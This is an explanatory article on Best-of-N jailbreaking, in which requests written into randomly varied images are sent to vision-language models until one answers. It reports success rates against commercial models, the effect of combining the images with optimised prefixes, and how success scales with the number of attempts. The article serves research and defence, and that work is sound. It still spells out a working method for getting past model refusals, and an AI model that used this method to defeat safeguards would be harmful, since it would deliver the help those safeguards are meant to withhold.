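# Best-of-N jailbreaking of vision-language models with randomly varied images

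## What is Best-of-N jailbreaking, and how does it work with images?

Best-of-N (BoN) jailbreaking is a way of getting an AI model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker sends many randomly altered versions of one request until the model answers one. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) wrote requests into images and randomly changed how the images looked with each attempt. Each of the six commercial models they tested eventually answered at least a quarter of the requests.

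Those six were vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) describe the usual design in *FigStep*. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, a connector converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes its answer from the picture and the user's text together. Because developers also train VLMs to read text in images, a question written in a picture can work much like a typed one.

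Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. They filter the training data, fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people prefer. These methods may not remove harmful information from the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give the harmful help anyway. Gong and colleagues use a weaker formal definition, under which an altered request counts as a jailbreak if it is more likely than the plain request to get a useful answer. A picture that works once in a thousand tries therefore qualifies if the plain request works even less often.

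Most people can reach the strongest commercial models only through a website or a programming interface. This is black-box access: they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the calculations done with them. Many interfaces let the user set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely word. At higher settings, it may refuse a question one time and answer the same question the next.

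### The loop

Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set of harmful requests, and ran the same loop on each. A program writes the request as words in a picture (a typographic image) and chooses the look of the picture at random. It sends the picture to the model with a short, fixed instruction to do what the picture says. A second model, the grader, judges whether the answer is harmful. If it is, the loop stops and the request counts as broken. Otherwise the program draws a new picture and tries again, up to a limit of N attempts, each consisting of one picture and one answer.

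Automatic graders make mistakes, and grading thousands of attempts makes a false positive more likely. Hughes and colleagues therefore screened out answers that were very short or only restated the request, then read every answer the grader had flagged. They used a fairly lenient standard, counting an answer as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete, though they report that most successes were comprehensive. The procedure could also undercount successes, because a false positive ended the search early and a request that might have succeeded on a later attempt could be recorded as a failure.

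The random visual changes are called augmentations, which alter the form of an input but leave its meaning readable. The program varies the width and height of the picture and scatters coloured blocks of different sizes, often overlapping, over a black background. It also varies the font, size, thickness, colour and position of the text. The wording stays the same, without the random letter scrambling and capitalisation used in the text-only experiments, so two attempts at one request differ only in appearance.

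The words must stay readable because a model that cannot make out a request cannot help with it. When the text runs over the edge of the picture, the program discards that picture and generates another. In the same paper's experiments with spoken requests, speeding up a recording until it was hard to understand brought success close to zero. Readability also matters for interpreting the results. If a person can read the same request in two pictures, but the model refuses one and answers the other, the refusal depended on something besides the request, whether the look of the picture or the randomness in the model's choice of words.

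### Why a rare failure is enough

The main measure in this work is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests in a test set for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. ASR differs from the per-attempt success probability *p*, which is the probability that one random attempt at a given request succeeds.

If a model refuses a hypothetical request 999 times in 1,000, each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all N fail is (1 − *p*)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N.

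| Attempts allowed (N) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A safety test that tried each such request once would find an ASR of about 0.1%. A test that allowed 1,000 attempts per request would find about 63% for the same model and requests, and both results would be correct. More attempts raise the chance of success unless *p* is exactly zero. In practice, *p* varies widely between requests, so some succeed within a few attempts and others still fail after thousands.

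### What the attacker does without

The loop doesn't need gradients, which are calculated from the model's weights and show how to change each pixel of an image to make a chosen answer more likely. It also doesn't need token probabilities, which are how likely the model considers each candidate for the next word or piece of a word. Some companies disclose these probabilities and others withhold them. At least one earlier text attack used them as a sign that a refusal was weakening.

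The attacker varies each picture at random, without using the results of earlier attempts. An earlier text attack called PAIR instead has a second language model read each failed attempt and write a better one. Because random attempts don't depend on each other, the attacker can send many at the same time, and there is some evidence that refinement would not help much. In tests on spoken requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash, Hughes and colleagues took recordings that had already worked and sped up the underlying speech by a tenth before applying the same alterations. The jailbreaks became about ten times less reliable. Hughes and colleagues suggest that step-by-step improvement may struggle because small changes to a working input tend to stop it from working. They did not run the same test on pictures.

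### Earlier attacks with images

Before this work, much of the research on image jailbreaks relied on gradients. The attacker starts with a picture and uses the gradients of a model with public weights to adjust the pixels step by step until the model is likely to give harmful answers. The resulting image often looks like noise to a person. It works very well on the model used to compute it, but it was unclear whether it would also work on a closed model, whose weights the attacker does not have.

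Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open VLMs. (The paper was first released as *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?*) They looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single images that would each get a model to comply with many different harmful requests. They jailbroke every model they attacked directly within 500 optimization steps, whether or not its language model had gone through safety training. The resulting images had almost no effect on other models. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

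Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image made to jailbreak one model worked on another only when the two were very similar. When two models had started from identical components and differed only in some extra training data, an image made for the first raised the harmfulness score of the second from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with roughly 87.5% on the model it was made for. Images computed on eight models that closely resembled the target could be almost fully effective. Someone attacking GPT-4o or Claude from outside had no such similar models to work with, so in 2024 these images looked like a weak threat to closed models. This conclusion is an inference, because Schaeffer and colleagues tested only open models, and they said they had not shown transfer to be impossible.

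Results from 2026 have weakened the inference. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) used one image for all requests, which is the harder version of the task. Their success rate averaged 32% on three small commercial models, a modest gain over the 20% that the same requests got with no attack. In *Mosaic*, Lan, Shen and colleagues (2026) computed images for individual requests and also altered the accompanying text. They reached 67% to 71% on GPT-4o, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the computed image, the same attack reached 40% to 45%, so the image added about 25 points. They too found that images worked markedly better when the practice model and the target came from the same family.

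*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures, with success rates of 42% on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues also trained small predictors on the target models' responses, and Lan and colleagues used the target's answers as feedback, so neither attack is strictly a transfer attack. Both teams' percentages also need some discounting, because their benchmark includes legal and financial advice, which were among the categories where Zhang and colleagues did best against GPT-5.6. Cui and colleagues dropped those topics from one of their own test sets, saying they could make success rates misleadingly high. Even so, images computed on open models now pose more than a small threat to closed ones, at least where the attacker can also query the target.

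Typographic images avoid the transfer problem because making one doesn't require access to a model's weights. In FigStep, Gong and colleagues wrote the forbidden request into an image with a single fixed layout and added a harmless-looking text prompt asking the model to complete what the image showed. The average success rate on six open VLMs was 82.5%. They attributed this to developers building the models around a language model trained to refuse typed requests, without giving the combined system matching safety training for images. Against GPT-4V and GPT-4o, they used a variant that split the text into innocuous-looking pieces. The fixed layout works less well on newer VLMs. Lan and colleagues observe that these models more readily recognise and reject a harmful request written openly in an image, and when Zhang and colleagues ran FigStep as a comparison in the autumn of 2026, its success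 rate was 17% on GPT-5.6 and 20% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Like FigStep, Best-of-N jailbreaking presents a request as written words in an image, but it tries many randomly varied versions instead of one carefully designed image.

### Origin and publication

Hughes and colleagues came up with the idea while red-teaming audio language models (attacking them to find their weaknesses). Outsiders had only black-box access to the leading audio models. Changing one property of a recording, such as its pitch or speed, raised the success rate by at most about five percentage points. This small gain led the team to guess that combining several random changes, and trying many such combinations, might work much better. They then extended the method to text and images.

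Six of the ten authors had also worked on the July 2024 transfer study by Schaeffer and colleagues. John Hughes, Sara Price, Aengus Lynch and Henry Sleight were affiliated with MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Hughes also worked at the speech-recognition company Speechmatics, and Lynch was also at University College London. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo were at Stanford University, and Fazl Barez was at the University of Oxford and Tangentic. Erik Jones, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma worked at Anthropic, which helped fund the project and whose Claude models were among the targets.

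Before going public, Hughes and colleagues disclosed the vulnerability to other leading AI laboratories through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They posted the paper on 4 December 2024 and revised it two weeks later. They also released their code so that others could use it to test defences.

The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, adds reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 to the list of systems the method gets past (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025). These models work through a problem at length before they answer. An earlier comment under the LessWrong post on *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reported an attack success rate of 69.2% for the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini. The commenter attributed a little extra robustness to the reasoning training.

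## How often did the image attack succeed, and what made it work?

Hughes and colleagues attacked six models that were current in 2024 but have since been superseded: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used 159 HarmBench requests, excluding those about copyright and those that come with a passage of context. They allowed up to 7,200 pictures per request and ran the models at temperature 1.

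The researchers sent images to the two OpenAI models on the low-fidelity setting, which gives the model a coarser version of the image. They also switched off an optional safety filter in Google's interface, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. The attack might therefore succeed less often against a Gemini product that keeps the filter on.

The table shows the ASR within 7,200 attempts, next to the result of the typed version of the attack at the same limit.

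| Model | ASR with images | ASR with typed text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 48% |

The attack succeeded on about 40 of the 159 requests (25%) against Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most resistant of the six models, and on about 140 (88%) against Claude 3 Opus. A request counts as a success if any one of its images works, so a model can have a high ASR and still refuse nearly every image.

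### Counting the successes

The automatic grader was GPT-4o, using HarmBench's grading instructions. Even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in every 1,000, the chance of at least one false flag in 7,200 attempts at a request would be 99.9%, so an attack that never worked would appear to succeed on almost every request. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every flagged answer themselves. They also excluded answers in which the model mistook the input for a coded message and tried to decipher it.

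A full run of 7,200 attempts on each of 159 requests produces more than a million answers, and the team reviewed only those the grader had flagged. Their review could therefore catch false alarms but not misses, and any harmful answer the grader missed still counted as a failure. These misses lower the ASR, as do false alarms that ended a search too early. The team attributes a levelling-off in Claude 3 Opus's results at high N to flagged answers that they later reclassified as harmless.

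The lenient standard for success, by contrast, raises the figures in the table. The team counted incomplete answers as successes because they thought even small fragments could help someone do harm. A stricter standard would lower the figures by an unknown amount, which might differ between models.

### Typed requests against pictures

The text attack succeeded more often than the image attack on every model, by 4 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by as much as 44 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, its success rate was 87%, compared with 56% for the image attack. This seems at odds with Gong and colleagues' explanation of FigStep, that developers had trained models to refuse typed requests but had neglected images. One might conclude that by late 2024 the commercial models resisted image attacks better than text attacks.

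The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the two attacks differ in more than the medium. The text attack also garbled the spelling of each request, which may itself help a request get past safety training, while the image attack left the wording intact. The OpenAI models also processed the images at a low-fidelity setting, which may have made small lettering hard for them to read.

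Plain inputs allow a fairer comparison, at least for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when each was typed as ordinary text and tried once. It answered none when the team wrote the same requests in plain white letters on black and tried each one 500 times. This agrees with the table, but a difference of one request on one model is weak evidence.

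The results for spoken requests are also evidence against any general rule that models are safer outside text. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, altered recordings reached an ASR of 59%, again with 7,200 attempts, compared with 48% for typed requests and 25% for images. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for other attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was considerably more vulnerable to a cipher presented in images than to a typed one, while the two versions worked about equally well on Gemini 3 Flash. When requests were disguised as analogies, typed versions worked better than images, with success rates of 68% and 52% on Gemini 3 Flash and 25% and 13% on GPT-5.2. Which medium is weaker seems to depend on the model and the attack.

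### Better pictures or just more tries?

An attempt may succeed because of how the picture looks or because of chance in the model's wording. Each new attempt varies both, so the headline figures don't separate the two effects.

Hughes and colleagues also tested pictures without variation, sending the same plain white-on-black image of each request 500 times at temperature 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no harmful answers in 79,500 attempts across 159 requests, which puts the average chance of success for a plain picture below about 1 in 26,000 (at 95% confidence). Even at that rate, 7,200 plain pictures per request would get harmful answers to at most about 24% of the requests, compared with 33% for the varied pictures. The true rate for plain pictures is probably much lower. The varied pictures also did clearly better than the plain one on the other models, and their advantage grew with the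 number of attempts.

Comparing both sides at 500 attempts would be more direct, but the published number for Sonnet can't be right. In the December 2024 text, Hughes and colleagues give an ASR of 56% for Sonnet with varied images, in a passage about 500 attempts. An attack that succeeds within 500 attempts has also succeeded within 7,200, so the ASR can't be 56% at 500 attempts and 33% at 7,200. The paper's cost table has 56.6% for Sonnet with typed text at 500 attempts, so the number was probably copied from the text experiments by mistake. The same passage also seems to swap two text results, giving 68% for Sonnet and 56% for GPT-4o where the cost table has 57% and 66%.

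The 33% looks sound, because Sonnet's ASR in a separate set of results is 31.6% after 6,000 pictures. Its ASR at 500 pictures must therefore be lower than that. Hughes and colleagues give no image figure for Sonnet in the abstract of the NeurIPS version, so the abstract does not resolve the discrepancy.

The plain-picture test has another weakness. The varied pictures have coloured blocks and odd lettering, so they all differ from the plain one as well as from one another. Perhaps any busy picture would succeed more often than the plain white-on-black one, even if the attacker sent the same busy picture every time. Ruling this out would require choosing one colourful picture for each request and sending it as many times as the varied ones.

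The team also reran the whole attack at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in the model's choice of words. With typed text, the ASR fell by only 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus. The largest drop was 27.7 points, on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had reached just 50% at temperature 1. They report that the image attack also worked better at temperature 1 but remained effective on all six models at temperature 0. Resending a plain typed request 500 times at temperature 0 barely raised the ASR on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. They didn't report this resending test for images.

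So changes to the input can account for most of the attack's success when the model's output for a given input is nearly fixed. At temperature 0, the companies' systems still gave slightly different answers to identical inputs because of rounding errors and the way the computation runs across many machines, but the team judged this a minor contributor. Lowering the temperature weakened the attack more with audio. The team suspects that audio systems filter the sound heavily before the model processes it, which would reduce the effect of the alterations.

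### What happened when the same picture went in again

If the attack works by finding special pictures, a picture that worked once should keep working. Hughes and colleagues sent each picture that had produced a harmful answer to the same model 100 more times at temperature 1.

| Model | Average share of replays that gave a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29% |
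| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 16% |

When resubmitted, successful images worked again an average of 25% of the time across the six models, and few worked every time. Text jailbreaks were slightly more repeatable, at about 30%, and audio jailbreaks less so, at 15%. A model's overall resistance to the attack did not predict how repeatable its jailbreaks were. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest ASR of the six, but the images that did jailbreak it were among the most repeatable.

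On average, replaying a picture that had already worked failed three times in four. The picture still seems to matter, though. If a request succeeded with about one in 1,000 random pictures, and all pictures were equally good, replaying the successful one would also work about once in 1,000 times. A replay rate near 25% for such a request would therefore show that the picture was much better than most. The published average can't establish this alone, because it mixes hard requests with easy ones that succeed with many pictures. Together with the results at temperature 0, it suggests that pictures differ a good deal in their chance of success and that even the best are unreliable.

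A made-up example shows why this favours an attacker who keeps changing the picture. Suppose that, for one request, 1 picture in 250 gets a harmful answer a quarter of the time and the others never do. The chance that a fresh random picture succeeds is then 1/250 × 1/4, or 0.001. An attacker who draws a new picture each time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. An attacker who draws one random picture and sends it 1,000 times has only about a 0.4% chance, because the picture must be one that can work.

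The per-attempt success probability is 0.001 in both cases. Changing the picture helps because a bad draw wastes one attempt instead of all 1,000. In this sense, the attack works by adding variance. The attacker doesn't need to know which pictures work, or to find one that always works, as long as some pictures sometimes work.

Hughes and colleagues hypothesize much the same thing. They suggest that varying the input increases the entropy of the model's output, or how widely its possible answers are spread, so repeated sampling is more likely to produce a harmful one. When they replayed text jailbreaks at temperature 0, most worked either nearly every time or hardly ever. That would fit the idea that the exact input largely determines the outcome once the model's choice of words is nearly fixed. They replayed the image jailbreaks only at temperature 1.

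### The search for a pattern

Hughes and colleagues looked for patterns in which text and audio alterations worked best, but found no substantial ones. Such patterns would let an attacker concentrate on the most effective alterations and a developer train the model against them.

For typed requests, the researchers gave models lists of altered requests that had succeeded and lists that had failed, asked for a description of each, and compared the descriptions. They found no significant difference, and the descriptions didn't identify anything that set apart the inputs that could jailbreak the models. This method is fairly limited, since it can only find differences that a language model can put into words.

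The audio tests were more exact, because the settings for speed, pitch, volume and background sound are numbers. The team applied 480 random combinations of settings to every spoken request. No combination worked on more than 4% of the requests for either Gemini 1.5 Flash or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best combination they built by hand, from alterations that had seemed promising, worked on 5% for Flash and 8% for Pro. They found no clear link between the topic of a request and the alterations that worked on it.

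The paper doesn't report the same analysis for images as it does for text and audio. The text and audio results don't rule out that large lettering works better than small, or low contrast better than high. The low replay rate shows that individual images are unreliable, but not that all kinds of images are equally likely to work.

The difficulty of each request was more predictable. The team ranked requests by how many attempts each took to break and compared the rankings between models. For typed requests, the rank correlation was usually between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means an identical order. The rankings also agreed moderately across text, images and audio. A request that was hard to break on one model therefore tended to be hard on another, though the number of attempts could differ greatly.

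### Adding a prefix

In further runs, Hughes and colleagues combined the random pictures with another kind of jailbreak, a passage of text optimised against the target model and placed before the request inside the picture. They tested three of the six models this way, with a limit of 6,000 attempts.

| Model | ASR, varied pictures alone | ASR with the prefix added | Attempts needed with the prefix to match pictures alone |
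|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.6% | 70.3% | 353 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 81.8% | 327 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.3% | 100% | 3 |

The prefix must account for much of these gains. To fit the longer text in the picture, the team fixed the size, thickness and position of the lettering. This removed some of the variation that the basic attack relies on, but success still rose sharply. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, three attempts with the prefix did as well as 6,000 without it, and random variation has little chance to help in only three attempts. The attempt counts exclude the queries used to find the prefix, although an attacker can reuse the same prefix for many requests.

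Separating the prefix's effect from that of the random changes would require the ASR for images with the prefix but no random changes. The nearest available comparison comes from typed requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the team used a different kind of prefix. That prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Random changes alone succeeded on 74.2% within 6,000 attempts, and the two together succeeded on 89.2%. In that test, the random changes clearly contributed more than the prefix. The result for Gemini 1.5 Flash suggests that the prefix contributed more there, so their relative effects probably differ between models.

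The team used a different prefix in that typed test because their usual method of finding one did not work on Claude models with typed text. Adapted to images, the usual method more than doubled the ASR on Sonnet. Sonnet had resisted the basic attack much better with images than with typed text, but it was more vulnerable to this prefix method with images.

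## Why does success rise predictably with more attempts?

Success rises steadily because some requests are far harder to jailbreak than others, so each increase in N lets the attack succeed on more of the harder ones. Hughes and colleagues found the curve regular enough to forecast. Later studies have proposed an explanation for this regularity and questioned whether it holds at large N, but all of their evidence comes from typed requests.

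### The fitted curve

For most models, in text, images and audio, the ASR closely followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = *a* × N^(−*b*)

The logarithm is natural, and *a* and *b* are positive constants fitted separately for each model and type of input. The left-hand side is 0 when every request has succeeded and grows as the ASR falls. The formula gives a straight line when the left-hand side is plotted against N with both axes logarithmic.

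The constant *a* sets the height of the line. At N = 1 the formula reduces to −log(ASR) = *a*, so a larger *a* means a lower success rate on a single attempt. The constant *b* sets the slope, which is how quickly extra attempts raise the ASR. If *b* is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut −log(ASR) in half, which is the same as taking the square root of the ASR. An ASR of 25% would then rise to 50% with ten times as many attempts, 71% with a hundred times as many and 84% with a thousand times as many.

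Hughes and colleagues report that *b* was similar for many models, while the height of the line varied a good deal. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, list fitted values for typed requests to six commercial models. Their *a* runs from 2.6 to 6.3 and their *b* from 0.26 to 0.49. They list no values for images, so the only image fits are the curves that Hughes and colleagues plotted. (Rylan Schaeffer also led the 2024 transfer study, and six of the ten authors of the 2025 paper had worked on the original Best-of-N study.)

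The data points behind the fits come from simulated runs. Repeating the whole attack many times would have cost too much, so Hughes and colleagues ran it once and recorded which attempts succeeded and failed for each request. They then drew attempts from each record in random order until they hit a success, and averaged 100 such runs. This technique, called bootstrapping, estimates the average ASR at each N.

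However, Schaeffer and colleagues note that the original attack stopped attempting a request once it succeeded, so the records contain very little data for estimating how hard that request is. If the procedure worked exactly as described, reshuffling could also move a success earlier but never later, which would raise the curve at small N and make its slope too shallow.

The results for some models did not follow a straight line. GPT-4o's curve bent slightly downwards, which means its attack success rate rose faster than a power law predicts.

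### Forecasts from 1,000 attempts

If the line is straight, the early attempts should predict the later ones. Hughes and colleagues fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts, then extended it to 7,200 for images and audio and 10,000 for text. The forecasts differed from the final ASR by an average of 6.3 percentage points for images, 4.4 for text and 2.5 for audio. The image forecasts were accurate for the two most resistant models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For all three input types, forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR.

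The team traced part of this error to the bootstrap, which assigns no chance of success to any request that failed in all of the first 1,000 attempts. They tried giving each of these requests a small chance instead, drawn at random from a range between the lowest success rate seen so far and about a thirtieth of that rate. They chose the width of the range using typed requests to GPT-4o mini.

For typed requests, the correction cut the forecast error from 5.0 points to 3.3 for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For images, the corrected forecasts were about twice the actual ASR, too high by 32 points for Sonnet and 26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

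A miss this large is understandable because the forecast for a model that resists most requests depends heavily on assumptions about the requests that have never succeeded, and 1,000 attempts provide little information about them. If the hardest request broken so far had taken about 1,000 attempts, the assumed range would imply that roughly two-thirds of the surviving requests break by attempt 7,200. On these two models, most of the requests were still unbroken at that point.

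### How unequal requests produce the curve

Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the power law is unexpected. If each attempt at a single request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^N, which shrinks exponentially. With *p* = 0.01, this chance is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. A power law falls much more slowly. In the Best-of-N data, they found that each request followed the exponential pattern, but the average over all requests followed a power law.

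Success rises predictably with more attempts because *p* varies widely across requests. The table gives the chance of at least one success for three imaginary requests, each ten times harder than the one before.

| Request | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.01 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| *p* = 0.001 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| *p* = 0.0001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
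| Mean ASR | 25% | 58% | 88% |

Each request's chance of success rises from near zero to near one over a fairly short range of the logarithmic scale of attempts. These ranges come one after another, so the mean success rate climbs gradually. Hughes and colleagues found a similar spread in the real requests. The number of attempts needed for a first success was distributed roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with about as many requests first succeeding between attempts 100 and 1,000 as between 10 and 100.

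Schaeffer and colleagues also worked out which spread of difficulty gives an exact power law. After N attempts, nearly all requests with *p* well above 1/N have broken and nearly all those with *p* well below 1/N have not, so the unbroken share is close to the share with *p* below about 1/N. If the density of *p* near zero (how thickly requests cluster around each value) is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1), then the share below 1/N is proportional to N^(−*b*), which is the power law.

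They proved that this condition is sufficient for large N and, under mild assumptions, also necessary. When *b* is less than 1, as in all their fits, the density increases as the per-attempt success probability approaches zero, so many requests are very hard to jailbreak. A smaller *b* means more of these hard requests, and the success rate rises more slowly with more attempts.

The curve changes if *p* is spread differently across requests. The unbroken share would fall exponentially if all requests had the same *p*, and would eventually do so if no request were harder than some fixed limit. This explains the one exception in the original data, Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model tested only on typed requests. The attack broke every request within the allowed attempts, so no large group of very hard requests slowed the rise in ASR, which was faster than any power law.

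It is an open question why the difficulty of requests follows this pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who build test sets deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat power law. If they are right, the fitted *b* depends partly on which requests HarmBench contains, and a different set could give the same model a different slope.

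### Forecasting from the spread of difficulty

The explanation suggests another way to forecast, which is to estimate how *p* varies between requests and calculate the curve from that. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that *p* follows a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero its density is proportional to *p*^(α−1), so it meets the condition for a power law, with α in the place of *b*. For large N it gives

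ASR ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When the ASR is close to 100%, 1 − ASR and −log(ASR) are almost equal, so C corresponds to *a* in the original formula.

To make a forecast, they send each request a fixed number of times, such as 100, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. They treat a request with no successes in 100 attempts as hard, not impossible. Their preferred formula starts from the measured ASR and multiplies the unbroken share by (n/N)^α, where n is the number of attempts already made. If 40% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts and α were 0.4, about 16% would remain unbroken after 1,000, for an ASR of 84%.

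Feng and colleagues tested three text attacks, including the text version of Best-of-N, on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with two graders. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline.

The baseline was easy to beat because it puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^N, which again treats every request without a success as unbreakable. A direct fit of the power law is a fairer comparison, and Feng and colleagues report that their method also beat it in both settings where they compared the two.

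The tests did not cover attacks with success rates as low as most of those in the image experiments. The true ASR at 1,000 attempts was between 72% and 100% in every test, while four of the six models in the image experiments were still at 56% or below after 7,200 attempts. The largest error was 6 points, for the text version of Best-of-N against GPT-4.1 mini.

Their results also show why the slope itself matters. On GPT-4.1 mini, the text version of Best-of-N started out less successful than ADV-LLM, a rival attack, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. A test limited to one attempt would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order for anyone able to make 15.

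### Does the power law hold at large N?

Two studies from 2026 report departures from the power law, and they disagree about the cause. Neither used images.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, repeatedly sampled answers to harmful text requests from open Llama and OLMo models. With the plain requests, the share still unbroken fell as a power law in the number of samples. They then added text that two established attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN, had crafted to weaken refusals. With a strong enough attack, the unbroken share also shrank by a constant factor with each further sample, so it eventually fell exponentially.

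Halder and colleagues' explanation is that a strong attack raises the success probability of even the hardest requests above some minimum. If that minimum is 1 in 1,000, for example, the exponential fall would become noticeable after about 1,000 samples. The effect depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. It was clear on Llama 3.2 3B, but a stronger commercial model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law under attack.

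Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that there is no fixed exponent. Biroli attacked five open text models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using up to 400 requests from the public AdvBench set. Most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which requires access to its weights. A check with altered letters gave similar results.

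Biroli tested two Qwen models with up to 10,000 attempts and found that the slope kept getting steeper, with the measured exponent rising from about 0.1 at 2 attempts to above 2 after hundreds of attempts. Biroli explains this by assuming that the logarithm of *p* follows a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are rarer under this assumption than under a Beta distribution, so the slope steepens as attempts increase.

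Biroli fitted the bell curve and the Beta distribution to results from 100 varied inputs per request, then used each to predict the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000. The bell curve's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, while the Beta distribution's were off by 1.7 on one and nearly 2 on the other. The main automatic grader was poor. In a human check of one model's answers, only 14% of those it had flagged were harmful. The exponent also drifted under a stricter grader, for which 79% of flagged answers were harmful.

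A steepening slope would fit both the downward bend for GPT-4o in the original study and its forecasts for less resistant models, which were too low. The flaws in the bootstrap could also explain the low forecasts.

Biroli attributes the exponential fall to the limited size of test sets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once N is large enough to break it, no harder request remains to slow the rise in success. In the example of three imaginary requests, the mean unbroken share falls from 42% at 1,000 attempts to 12% at 10,000 and 0.0015% at 100,000, because there is no fourth, harder request. When Biroli repeated the analysis with larger subsets of requests, the exponential fall began later, as one would expect if the size of the set caused it.

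That is good evidence about Biroli's data, but it doesn't settle what happened in the experiments by Halder and colleagues. Biroli assumes that every variation is random and independent, and explicitly excludes attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN, which improve their text step by step. A strong attack might really raise the minimum success probability, in which case adding more requests would not delay the exponential fall.

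### Could the attack break any request?

Hughes and colleagues write that the trend suggests Best-of-N "may eventually jailbreak any target request", but that this needs confirming at much larger N. The fitted formula can't support the claim by itself. For any positive *b*, *a* × N^(−*b*) shrinks towards zero as N grows and the ASR approaches 100%, so anyone who fits this formula has already assumed that every request eventually breaks.

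The claim is true only if *p* is above zero for every request. If *p* were exactly zero for a tenth of them, the ASR would level off at 90%, and the early part of the curve might still look like a power law. A model that samples from all possible words gives every answer some probability, but a probability of one in a trillion makes no practical difference to an attacker. Safeguards around the model could also block an answer that the model would otherwise produce.

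The image results give little evidence about which requests have a *p* of zero. About 119 of the 159 requests never succeeded against Gemini 1.5 Pro. If a request fails 7,200 times in a row, its *p* is probably somewhere between zero and about 1 in 2,400. The shape of the curve at large N depends on these requests.

The theory also applies less well to images, because it describes what happens when few requests remain unbroken. At an ASR of 88%, −log(ASR) is 0.13 and the unbroken share is 0.12, so a power law in one is nearly a power law in the other. At 25%, they are 1.39 and 0.75, too far apart for that approximation to hold. Image ASRs are 25% to 56% on four of the six models, so the straight line is an observed pattern that the theory does not yet explain.

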